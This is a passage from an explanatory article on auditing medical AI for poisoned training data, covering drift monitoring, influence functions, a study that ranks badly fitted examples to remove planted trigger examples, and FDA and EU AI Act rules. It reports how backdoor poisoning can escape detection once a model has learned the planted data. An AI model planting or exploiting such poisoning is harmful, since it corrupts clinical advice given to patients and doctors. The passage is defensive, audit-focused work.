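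Monitoring for drift means comparing a model's recent inputs, answers and errors with earlier ones. It could reveal poisoned data that enter when a hospital retrains a model. But if the model was already corrupted when the hospital bought it, its behaviour may never change, leaving no drift to detect. Hospitals would also have to distinguish an attack from ordinary drift. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a simulation of administrative AI in primary care, notes that no one had yet tested this for the attacks it considers, even on simulated data.

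The most specific audit traces one wrong prediction back to the training records behind it. This is easy for the warfarin formula, because the weights used for its certificate also give the contribution of each recorded dose. For a neural network, the direct method is to remove each record in turn, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes, which takes far too long with thousands of records.

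*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced a way to estimate how removing a training record would change a model's predictions, without retraining the model. In one test, the researchers trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital soon after discharge. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 who had not, leaving four children, and the model then misjudged many other children. When they traced one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times more influential than the next record. The method had found the cause of the error, but all four records were correct, so a doctor still had to work out what was wrong.

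An auditor can also look for suspicious records without starting from a known error. Wan and colleagues ranked their training examples by how badly a partly trained model fitted them. Removing the worst 6.3 percent, or about 315 examples, eliminated half of the 100 planted ones. After retraining, the model misjudged 35.2 percent of the negative texts containing the trigger, down from 92.8 percent, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points. The planted examples still fitted badly after two passes through the data, but after six the model had learned them so well that removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2 percent of the data. A hospital that doesn't know whether its data are poisoned would have no obvious way to choose when to rank its records.

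### What American and European rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. A developer can submit a plan for retraining and testing the software, and can then make the planned changes without a new application. But each update can bring in corrupted data. Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA's guidance for concentrating on drift and not requiring tests of resistance to poisoning.

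In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA lists data poisoning among the security threats and asks developers to explain where their data came from and how they established the correct labels. FDA guidance is a recommendation, so developers may meet the legal requirements in other ways. A federal law in force since March 2023 requires makers of connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, but it doesn't mention training data.

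The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Developers must also document where the data came from. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, though the Act prescribes no particular test, as Abtahi and colleagues note. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The physicians in Lahore had taken a course on evaluating AI, but flawed advice still affected their scores.

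None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

By March 2027, the European Commission must adopt detailed rules for the European Health Data Space, which will connect the health data of about 450 million people in 27 countries. Abtahi and colleagues want those rules to require security checks on vendors, tests with simulated attacks and, where countries train models together, averaging methods that limit any one participant's influence.
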